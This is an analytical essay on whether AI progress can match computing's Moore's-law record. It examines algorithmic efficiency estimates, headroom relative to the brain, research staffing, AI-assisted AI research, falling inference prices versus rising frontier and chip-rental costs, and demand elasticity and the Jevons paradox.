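| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Not given | Known innovations, 2012 to 2023 |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 | All training, 2023 to 2025 |
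| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 10 times | 2 to 50 | All training, as of February 2026 |

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and reason. MIRI's range of 2 to 200, with a central guess of 20, is its forecast for the following year.

The line-drawing method can produce absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that this would imply a gain of 5 to the power of 12, or 244 million times, a year. The statistical method, however, treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date, and correcting this might make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

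Estimates can also differ because they measure different things. MIRI measures how fast other developers can catch up with an existing model, which is easier than pushing the frontier forward. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so the saving looks like a better algorithm even though someone had to train the larger model first.

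Much of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that the main source is cleaner and better-chosen training data. He points out that the data-labeling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from leading AI developers. Better data would help explain why models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

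*Algorithmic progress in language models* implied that the compute needed for a given result fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations were responsible by removing improvements from a small modern model one at a time. Most made less than a twofold difference. Together, the tested improvements cut compute by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older kind of language model, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

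Larger runs explained much of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers, the design behind nearly all language models since 2017, at a range of sizes. The transformers' error fell faster as compute grew, so their compute advantage rose from about 8 times at a high error level to 29 times at a lower one. Extended to 2023 levels of compute, the curves give an advantage of 352 times. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 in 2022 by learning to balance model size and data correctly. All other changes added a factor of about 2.6, for a total of 3,360. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

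A developer who never used more than 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained about 20-fold from better algorithms in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law delivers in the same time. Algorithms improved faster than chips only for developers who kept buying more compute. Gains from scale-dependent methods would shrink if limits on power or money stopped compute from growing. Ord assumed that better algorithms only lower the cost of each step by a constant factor, but the transformer changed the exponent. None of the later improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested noticeably changed it again.

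The evidence has clear limits. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the headline figure depends on extrapolating the curves by five orders of magnitude. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimated a 6,930-fold gain, twice the revised total. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found negligible changes in the exponents. The study also leaves out everything since 2023, including reasoning.

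Other recent studies support the idea that much of the improvement came from scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the top models' training compute rose almost 5,000-fold, far more than their gain from better algorithms, which mattered more for small models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six tests, the best score for a given amount of pre-training compute stayed about the same as for earlier models, but in mathematical reasoning it kept rising. Threefold annual algorithmic progress would have raised scores on more of the tests, unless much of it came from methods the tests do not capture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. That seems reasonable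 for the frontier, though the lower half of the range is more likely for gains that don't depend on more compute.

### Is there room for twelve orders of magnitude?

No one has calculated a firm limit for algorithms like the thermodynamic one for chips. The human brain offers a substitute, because it shows that learning from far less text and compute is possible. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses it to estimate that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude. The steps are:

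1. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, if it exceeded GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2.
3. If each operation in GPT-6 were as useful as one in a brain, the brain would be more efficient by 5 orders of magnitude.
4. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's would add another 4 to 10.

The total is 9 to 15, and the midpoint of 12 happens to equal the room for improvement that chips had in 1965. Forethought calls the estimate a rough research note and is less confident in it than in its other work.

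The second step is out of date. The largest known training run in 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, the largest runs in late 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷, a twentieth of what Forethought assumed. The gap to the brain would then be a little under 4 orders of magnitude.

The figure for the brain is much less certain. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so 10²⁴ FLOP assumes that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Nobody can measure this rate directly, and an error of two orders of magnitude either way would not be surprising. The estimate also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the structure of a newborn's brain. But a frontier model learns far more facts and languages than any person, so comparing it with one lifetime understates how much it learned from its compute.

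The fourth step contributes the most and has the least evidence. Forethought's reasons for it are plausible: people spend little of their lives on focused study, some learn much faster than others, and biology restricts what a brain can be. But none of these reasons shows how large the step should be. Without this step, the headroom is about 4 orders of magnitude, or perhaps 2 to 6 given the uncertainty about the brain.

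Even 2 orders of magnitude of headroom would pass the test, which requires only one. At a threefold gain each year, 4 orders of magnitude would last a little over 8 years and 12 would last 25. At a tenfold gain, they would last 4 and 12 years. The harder requirement is that engineers have a workable way to use the headroom. Chip makers in 1975 knew that they needed to print finer lines, whereas AI researchers know that more efficient learning is possible but not which method would achieve it, and the last invention on the scale of the transformer is almost ten years old.

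### Researchers and experiments

Improvement also depends on how much research each step takes. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth in chip density with the number of researchers working on it. They found that research effort grew by about 7% a year for four decades just to keep the pace constant. By the end of that period, doubling the density took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

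AI companies have expanded far faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that total staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow 18-fold in three and a half years.

AI research also needs compute for experiments, even though the research is meant to reduce how much compute AI needs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute on final training runs in 2024 and 90% on experiments and other development work. They assume that experimental compute has tripled each year, in line with the world's stock of AI chips.

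In chips, density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, or about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency, researchers and experimental compute all triple each year, so AI gets only one doubling of efficiency for each doubling of effort. By this measure, ideas have been about five times harder to find in AI than in chips.

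That comparison may understate AI's return on research effort, because staff counts at a few fast-growing companies include salespeople and managers, and many new researchers were already doing similar work elsewhere. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year. With that figure and threefold annual progress, AI also gets about five doublings for each doubling of staff. The true return is probably between these estimates, since new ideas spread between companies but the leading developers now keep many of their methods secret.

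In either case, AI developers cannot keep adding staff at the present rate. A company with 5,000 employees that grew 2.3-fold a year would have about 20 million after ten years, whereas chip makers could add researchers at 7% a year for decades. AI developers will have to accept slower progress, find more productive methods or get much of the research done by AI.

### AI that does AI research

Cheaper computers also helped engineers design the next chips, since no one could lay out millions of transistors by hand. But even with better design software, the industry still needed more people. The 18-fold increase in researchers came during the same decades.

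The equivalent loop in AI is already more direct, because the product can write code for its successor. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reports that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier developers now code entirely through AI systems. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* measured the effect on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that contributors completed a very large piece of code on about 8% of working days by mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. OpenAI also reports that the share of research compute going to its internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

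OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol made itself cheaper to run by rewriting its own kernels, the core code that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*). The model found calculations that it could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. Together with related improvements, these changes cut the cost of serving the model by 20%.

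That saving is useful but small compared with the usual pace of algorithmic progress. A 20% cut lets the same chips do 1.25 times as much work, which developers gain in about ten weeks if algorithms improve threefold a year. Kernels also have limited room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code running at half of a chip's capacity can only become twice as fast. AI could therefore speed up progress greatly for a while, until the parts that are easy to optimize approach their limits.

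Decades of progress would require AI to come up with new methods as well. As of mid-2026, AI agents could do the engineering in AI research but struggled with other critical parts. Cunningham and colleagues collected similarly mixed evidence. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem but usually fail at complex debugging. One study found that AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, while another found weaknesses in both judgement and execution.

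Models are getting better at deciding what to try next. In a comparison by Anthropic that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers at research decisions half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a model running later stages of training from a fairly vague instruction. It also reports Anthropic's assessment that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, with people making only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. Those few decisions could matter more than all the others if they include one that leads to an advance as important as the transformer.

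### Could the loop sustain itself?

Economists have tried to work out when this loop would accelerate without additional researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the return on research effort, the rise in research effort from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the points gained from more efficient algorithms. Progress accelerates if the product exceeds 1. If the return is 1 and more efficient algorithms add 6.5 points, each additional point has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

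To estimate the actual figure, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive with AI. The company's models had gained 16 points since its first coding agent. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a twofold gain would mean only 4% per point. But the threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the return doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, so even the present loop might be strong enough.

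Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, splits the question into two conditions. AI has to take over more of the tasks that make up AI research, or the remaining human tasks will slow the whole process. It also has to do more work with each unit of compute, because a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Each condition has a ratio that must exceed 1, and success on one cannot make up for failure on the other.

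For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of work per unit of compute by the growth rate of research staff. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, so the ratio is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At that ratio, each doubling of accumulated research raises efficiency just enough to support the next doubling.

For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon. Each doubling of the horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to training compute, which he holds fixed. The resulting ratio is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The 60% figure depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. But even with his lowest estimate of how fast longer horizons reduce human work, the ratio would be about 1.4.

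Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges for all his inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, so progress accelerated without any growth in chips or staff. In another 37%, only the capability condition held. He warns that 49% is not the probability of such an acceleration, because the result depends on the ranges he chose.

The rate of efficiency progress matters more than all of Tadepalli's other inputs combined. He averages four estimates of it, giving half the weight to one based on the falling price of running models. Using only that estimate would raise the efficiency ratio to 1.36, while using only the progress that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale would lower it to 0.1. Developers could greatly reduce this uncertainty by publishing how much compute their models need for the same work each year.

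AI progress doesn't need to accelerate by itself to match computing's record, since progress in chips never did. AI researchers who worked for the price of electricity and chips could supply the growing research effort that Bloom and colleagues found necessary, even if each new idea took more work than the last. But they would still need to run experiments, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. In one study he cites, researchers can either easily make up for a shortage of compute or not make up for it at all, depending on how compute is measured. If every promising idea has to be tested at full scale, even a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

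## Whether the cost of AI is falling

By Moore's figures, the price of a transistor fell 5 million-fold in about 35 years, which is 36% a year, or a halving every 19 months. When whole processors were improving fastest, their performance per dollar grew by 48% a year, so the price of a given level of performance fell by about a third a year. Studies of AI usually express such falls as multiples. In those terms, transistors became 1.55 times cheaper each year and processors 1.48 times.

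There are four ways to measure the same trend in AI, and they disagree:

| Series | Trend | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Price at fixed capability | Falls 5- to 10-fold a year | April 2024 to November 2025 |
| Frontier cost of running a model | Rises 3- to 18-fold a year | April 2024 to November 2025 |
| Price-performance of AI chips | Improves 1.49-fold a year | 2023 to 2025 |
| Rent of an Nvidia B200 chip | Rose 28% in six months | May to November 2026 |

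### The price of a given score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run models through whole tests. They took Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model read and wrote during a test, and multiplied those tokens by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. The prices came from the Internet Archive's old copies of pages from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. Hans Gundlach also led *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which used different data.

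Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, they had 138 price points for 93 models, because a model gets a new point whenever its price changes. For SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, they had only 21 points for 19 models. They then fitted this equation to each test:

log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

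The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. β₁ measures how much more a better score costs on a given date, and β₂ measures how the price of the same score changes over time. For example, if β₂ is −1.67 a year, the price is multiplied by e^−1.67, or 0.19, each year, a 5.3-fold fall.

The main results exclude any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price, since a buyer who cared only about those two things would never choose it. The table gives the annual fall in price as a multiple.

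| Test | Best-value models | 90% interval | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | – | 1.6 |

A fivefold fall in a year is a fall of 80%, far more than the 36% a year for transistors in Moore's figures. The software result is much weaker than the other two. A multiple below 1 means the price rose, so the SWE-bench Verified data are compatible with no fall.

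The price also fell much faster in the highest band of GPQA scores, at 31-fold a year, than in the lowest, at 1.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of more capable models may rely more on distillation and on mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. Another likely reason is that a new capability first appears in a large, inefficient model, whose cost can be cut a lot. Once a small model can do the same work, most of the remaining savings come from better chips.

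Older prices collected by Epoch AI partly support this. The lowest price of a model that matches GPT-3's score on a test of general knowledge fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.20 two years later, or about 17-fold a year. It then fell to $0.07 by October 2024, a rate of only 3.5-fold a year. But the price of matching GPT-4's score on the same test was still falling at an increasing rate in early 2025. If the slowdown is general, AI differs from chips, because transistors got cheaper at a roughly steady pace for decades. AI prices would then keep falling rapidly only as long as new capabilities kept arriving.

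### Why some estimates reach 900-fold

In March 2025, Epoch AI published a much higher range of price declines, from 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on the same science questions fell 40-fold a year. One reason for the gap is that Epoch AI compared prices per token. A reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer, because it writes far more tokens. Epoch AI's data also start earlier, when the market was new, and include far fewer models for each score.

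The most extreme figures come from short periods. The fastest fall in Epoch AI's data is based on four models released within seven months, from GPT-4o at $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to Microsoft's Phi 4 at $0.12 that December. The fitted trend line shows the price falling about 53-fold in that time, which works out to almost 900-fold if the same pace continued for a full year. No price has been shown to fall 900-fold in an actual year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

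The estimate of 5- to 10-fold is better for judging a long-run trend, because it counts all the tokens a buyer pays for and uses many more models. But it covers only 20 months, compared with Moore's 35 years.

### What the best model costs

The same researchers found the opposite trend at the frontier, where the cost of running each test on the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If, for example, inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times more of it, the new record holder costs 10 times as much to run as the old one. Reasoning models raised costs in this way. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

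Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress was associated with higher spending. Among the best-value models, the logit of the GPQA score rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 when they held the price of running the test constant, so about half of the progress was associated with higher spending. The share was smaller in mathematics (15%) and software (19%). These are correlations, and they don't hold in every sample. Controlling for price made no difference among the seven GPQA record holders, though seven models are too few to be conclusive.

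The price of a fixed level of capability has collapsed, but list prices for flagship models have barely fallen. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, collected by Woolf (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June | 10 | 50 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | June | 5 | 30 | 0.50 |
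| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 5 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September | 10 | 50 | 0.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | 10 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | 4 | 20 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 29 September | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |

For a mix of three input tokens to every output token, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, GPT-4o cost $7.50 in 2024, and GPT-6 Astra cost $20 in September 2026. The token price of a top model thus fell by less than half in three and a half years, and it did not fall steadily.

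*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found a similar split in prices from 2020 to 2026. Cheap models halved in price every 1.10 years and mid-priced ones every 1.55 years, while flagship prices followed no clear trend. Du sorts models partly by price, so a model that gets much cheaper moves to a lower tier. This makes price drops within each tier look smaller than they were, but it doesn't affect the finding that companies kept charging high prices for their best models.

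Cheaper models caught up quickly in 2026. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than four weeks earlier at five times the price.

### One task at 2023 and 2026 prices

An agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps, has to reread the whole conversation at each step. Providers store, or cache, the work of reading the earlier text and charge less to reuse it. According to Woolf, cached input makes up 96 to 99% of what coding agents use, so the last column of the price table matters more than it seems to.

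Suppose a company used GPT-4 to answer a customer's question in 2023, which took 2,000 tokens. In 2026, it uses an agent to fix a software bug. The agent takes 50 steps and rereads an average of 60,000 tokens at each, for a total of 3 million cached input tokens. It also reads 60,000 new tokens and writes 40,000. These quantities are illustrative, but the prices are real.

| Work | Tokens | Average price per million tokens | Cost |
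|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers a question, March 2023 | 2,000 | $37.50 | $0.075 |
| Phi 4 answers the same question, December 2024 | 2,000 | $0.12 | $0.00024 |
| Claude Fable 5 fixes a bug, June 2026 | 3.1 million | $1.81 | $5.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 fixes the same bug, September 2026 | 3.1 million | $1.08 | $3.35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol fixes the same bug, late September 2026 | 3.1 million | $0.26 | $0.82 |

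Anyone who still wants only the answer pays about 300 times less than in 2023. A company that moves on to fixing bugs with GPT-6.1 Sol pays about 140 times less per token but 11 times more per task, so its bill grows even though every listed price has fallen. But the company gets much more valuable work for its money, so the larger bill doesn't mean that AI has become more expensive.

The example also suggests that Woolf overestimates the effect of Fable 5.1's cheaper caching. He estimates that cutting the price of cached input by 75% made the model 70 to 75% cheaper to use. That would be right if cached input made up nearly all of the spending. In the example, cached input is 97% of the tokens, but output tokens are so expensive that it is only 54% of the cost, so the bill falls by 40%.

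### Chips are cheaper to buy and more expensive to rent

The performance per dollar of AI chips has risen at about the peak rate that processors achieved. Epoch AI estimates that it rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. It calculates this by dividing the total performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. The measure weights each operation by the length of its numbers, so switching to shorter number formats does not inflate it.

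Performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. But the longer record is consistent with the same average, 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times better, which makes it 37 times more cost-effective after nine years.

Companies that rent chips, by contrast, have seen prices fall and then recover. The H100 rental index published by Silicon Data, a firm that tracks chip and token prices, fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, according to Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025). Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* shows that it was back up to $3.10 by 21 November 2026, slightly above its level two years earlier, even though the chip was by then four years old. Rents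 for newer chips rose faster. The rent for immediate use of the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose 28% between May and November 2026, while the rates for 12-month and 24-month contracts rose 22% and 14%, according to Silicon Data figures reported in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* (in Chinese).

Demand for AI chips had outrun supply, and by September 2026 *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported that the supply of rental chips had "gone to zero". *Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market* explains that Nvidia had committed its Blackwell output to the largest cloud companies through mid-2026, which left smaller firms competing for the older H100s. Memory, network switches and power equipment had also become more expensive, so new servers cost more even when chips were available. Temple 8's investor newsletter *The Architecture of the Future* predicted that rising prices for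 high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor, would make a $40,000 B200 more expensive to replace after a year than it had been to buy. These last two sources write for people who lend against chips or invest in them, so they may overstate how well chips hold their value.

The shortage may already be easing. In late 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus of servers and several weeks of falling rental prices. Rental prices change from month to month with supply and demand, so they tell us little about the long-run cost of computing. But a company that has to rent chips during a shortage doesn't benefit from the 49% annual improvement.

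### Lower costs or thinner margins

While rents rose, token prices fell sharply. Silicon Data's token index dropped from $0.79 per million tokens to $0.65 in one week of November 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) concludes that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge, and that the gap is growing. If so, investors have been subsidizing customers and could stop.

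The token index alone cannot establish that the cost of AI is falling. It is an average weighted by use, so it also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no price changes. A newer chip also produces more tokens an hour. Temple 8 puts the B200 at about 12,300 tokens a second with 4-bit numbers and the H100 at about 3,000. In November the B200 rented for $6.94 an hour, 2.2 times as much as an H100. On those figures, its tokens cost about 45% less to produce.

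A rough calculation still suggests that margins shrank in 2026. Woolf cites data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models, showing that the average cost per token fell to 43% of its April level by October. Meanwhile, the B200's rent rose by about 28%. A seller renting B200s at current rates would have needed about three times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep the same margin. Algorithms take about a year to improve that much, so the rest of the six-month price drop must have come from customers switching to cheaper models, long contracts at older rents, or lower profits.

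The timing of the cuts also suggests that sellers gave up some profit. OpenAI released its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in late June 2026 and cut its price by 80% five weeks later. The News International's *OpenAI may cut prices before Anthropic does, report says* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, had already reported that OpenAI was considering steep cuts to win back business customers. Stenlund's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic* (2026) links the cuts to the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, which were gaining business customers in the United States and Europe. In September, Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had released cheaper models within hours of each other.

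OpenAI attributes its cuts to efficiency. In its July 2026 announcement, it cites the 20% saving from Sol's kernel work and experiments by Sol that made token generation over 15% more efficient. Even if the two gains add up fully, they save about 30%, far less than 80%. OpenAI also mentions years of earlier improvements, so it may have been passing on old savings.

The price cut, which came without any change to the model, greatly affects how fast AI seems to be getting cheaper. OpenAI says Luna matches the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6 cents on the dollar per task, a 17-fold fall in price at fixed capability. At Luna's original price, the figure would have been about 30 cents, a 3.3-fold fall.

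Open-weight models offer a better way to separate cost from margin. Any company can run them, so competition keeps their price close to the cost of the hardware. Gundlach and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in open-weight prices mostly to technical progress. The price of the best-value open-weight models fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA and 4.7-fold in mathematics. Dividing by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware leaves a 3.2- to 3.3-fold yearly gain from better algorithms. Using the newer hardware estimate of 49% would lower this only to 3.1. On GPQA, prices across all best-value models fell only slightly faster than those of open-weight models, but in mathematics they fell 2.5 times as fast, which suggests that competition also reduced margins there.

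This estimate depends heavily on which models it includes. Among all open-weight models, including those that are poor value, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have produced. The researchers reply that many developers optimize for speed or for skills the test doesn't measure. That is reasonable, and customers can choose the best-value models anyway, but the threefold figure describes the best practice in the market rather than the average.

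Shrinking margins also cannot explain the longer trend. A seller that charges five times its costs can cut prices only fivefold before further cuts make it lose money on every sale, but the price of matching GPT-3's score fell more than 850-fold in three years. A price war can exaggerate the decline in a year like 2026, and prices might even rise for a while when it ends. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have to show investors a sustainable business before they go public, which gives them a reason to stop selling at a loss. Still, most of the fall in prices since 2021 must reflect lower costs, so AI comfortably passes the test of falling unit costs.

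### The best machine was always expensive

A rising cost for the most advanced AI would not by itself set AI apart from earlier computing. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the 1970s, cost about $8 million, and Frontier, the fastest supercomputer in 2022, cost about $600 million. That is an increase of roughly 10% a year before adjusting for inflation. Over the same decades, the price ordinary buyers paid for the older machines' performance fell to almost nothing. Top AI chips follow the same pattern, but their prices rose faster, by about 21% a year from the P100 to the GB300.

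The cost of running the best AI model at least tripled each year. If that continued, a task that cost $5 on the best model would cost over $1,000 five years later, even if the cost only tripled each year. Few customers would pay that for most work, so developers would have to earn their money from cheaper models, and only a few rich buyers would use the best ones.

The increase probably won't continue at that rate. The 3- to 18-fold estimate comes from 20 months in which developers switched to models that write out their reasoning, and that switch happens only once. In 2026, Anthropic kept Fable's input and output prices the same between versions and lowered the price of cached input. The cost of a whole task could still rise if newer models use more tokens, and few developers publish how many their models need. The cost of training the best model is also growing by about 3.5 times a year,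 according to Epoch AI. Computer buyers could wait a few years and get a desktop machine that matched a supercomputer from the previous decade. AI customers are getting the same bargain within months, but someone has to keep paying to develop the best models, and that cost has so far grown much faster than the cost of the best computers.

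## Whether demand grows faster than prices fall

Developers can keep paying for better models out of sales only if customers spend more in total as prices fall. Whether customers do so depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each 1% fall in price. For large changes, it is best calculated with logarithms. If the price falls to a fraction P of its old level and the quantity bought grows by a factor of Q, then

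elasticity = ln Q / ln (1 / P)

Total spending changes by a factor of P × Q. If the price halves:

- With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 1.41 times as much and spend 29% less.
- With an elasticity of 1, they buy twice as much and spend the same.
- With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 2.83 times as much and spend 41% more.

By Moore's figures, the price of a transistor fell 5 million-fold over about 35 years while shipments rose 300 million-fold. This gives a rough historical estimate of the price elasticity of demand of ln 300,000,000 / ln 5,000,000, or about 1.3. The same figures imply that revenue grew 60-fold, or about 12% a year, although Moore put the growth at about 80-fold. Either way, revenue grew slightly faster than the cost of a leading factory, which rose by 11% a year, so chipmakers could pay for the next one. With an elasticity of 0.9, the same fall in price would have cut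 revenue by almost 80%.

The true elasticity was probably lower than 1.3, because inflation and economic growth would have raised revenue even at constant prices. If they added 6% a year to revenue, the elasticity was about 1.13. Demand for chips still responded more to falling prices than demand for electric light did. Tunguz (2026) notes in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that the use of lighting grew 25,000-fold while revenue from it stayed a constant share of the economy.

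### The Jevons paradox

People who expect spending on AI to keep growing often cite the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal use had risen sharply after better steam engines reduced the coal needed for each task. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees the same effect in AI because companies run more agents when tokens get cheaper (Fortune, 2026).

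The paradox requires an elasticity of demand above one. Suppose a new engine does twice as much work per tonne of coal, which halves the fuel cost of each job. If the elasticity of demand for engine work is 1.5, customers want 2.83 times as much work, and the engines burn 1.41 times as much coal. If the elasticity is 0.5, they burn 29% less. At a constant coal price, spending on coal changes in the same proportion.

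In AI, computing power takes the place of coal, and tokens take the place of engine work. A rise in token use alone therefore does not establish the paradox, since people buy more of almost anything when it gets cheaper. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, reports that Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, 330 times as many. If the cost per token had fallen 330-fold over those two years, the total cost would not have changed.

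Dubach also explains why demand might have an elasticity of exactly one. Suppose a bank has budgeted $2 million for AI to review contracts, and the price of tokens falls tenfold. The bank can review ten times as many contracts, but the manager would find it hard to argue that a cheaper product deserves a bigger budget. Token use grows tenfold and spending stays at $2 million.

Slok's evidence has two weaknesses. Fortune compares a fall of more than 90% in token prices since 2023 with a doubling of spending since late 2025, so the two figures cover different periods. The spending figure also comes from Silicon Data's token index, which measures dollars per million tokens rather than total spending, so it may have doubled only because customers moved to more expensive models.

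### What happens when one seller cuts its price

A simple comparison of prices and sales can't measure the elasticity, because better models both cost more and attract more users. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, avoided this problem by comparing companies that sell the same open-weight model. Their data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. The data included 32,539 observations, each recording one provider's sales of one model on one day.

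Controlling only for the date gave an elasticity of 0.55. Comparing providers of the same model raised it to 1.08. The preferred estimate, 1.11, also controls for lasting differences between providers and daily changes in each model's popularity. Its standard error is 0.22, so the 95% confidence interval is about 0.7 to 1.5.

An elasticity of 1.11 for one provider implies a lower one for the whole market, because some of the sales a provider gains by cutting its price come from its competitors. Suppose two providers each sell 100 units and one cuts its price by 10%. Its sales rise to about 112. If 9 of the 12 extra units come from customers of the other provider, the market grows from 200 units to 203, or 1.5%. The average price has fallen by about 5%, so the market's elasticity is only about 0.3. The share of sales taken from the other provider is invented, but some switching always takes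 place, and it disappears if every provider cuts its price at once. Demirer and colleagues therefore infer that short-run demand in the whole market was too inelastic for the Jevons paradox to occur.

That inference is sound for day-to-day price changes, but it may not hold over several years, because companies need time to redesign their software after a price cut. Demirer and colleagues make the same point, and they think the huge growth in token use is consistent with demand responding much more to price falls that last for years.

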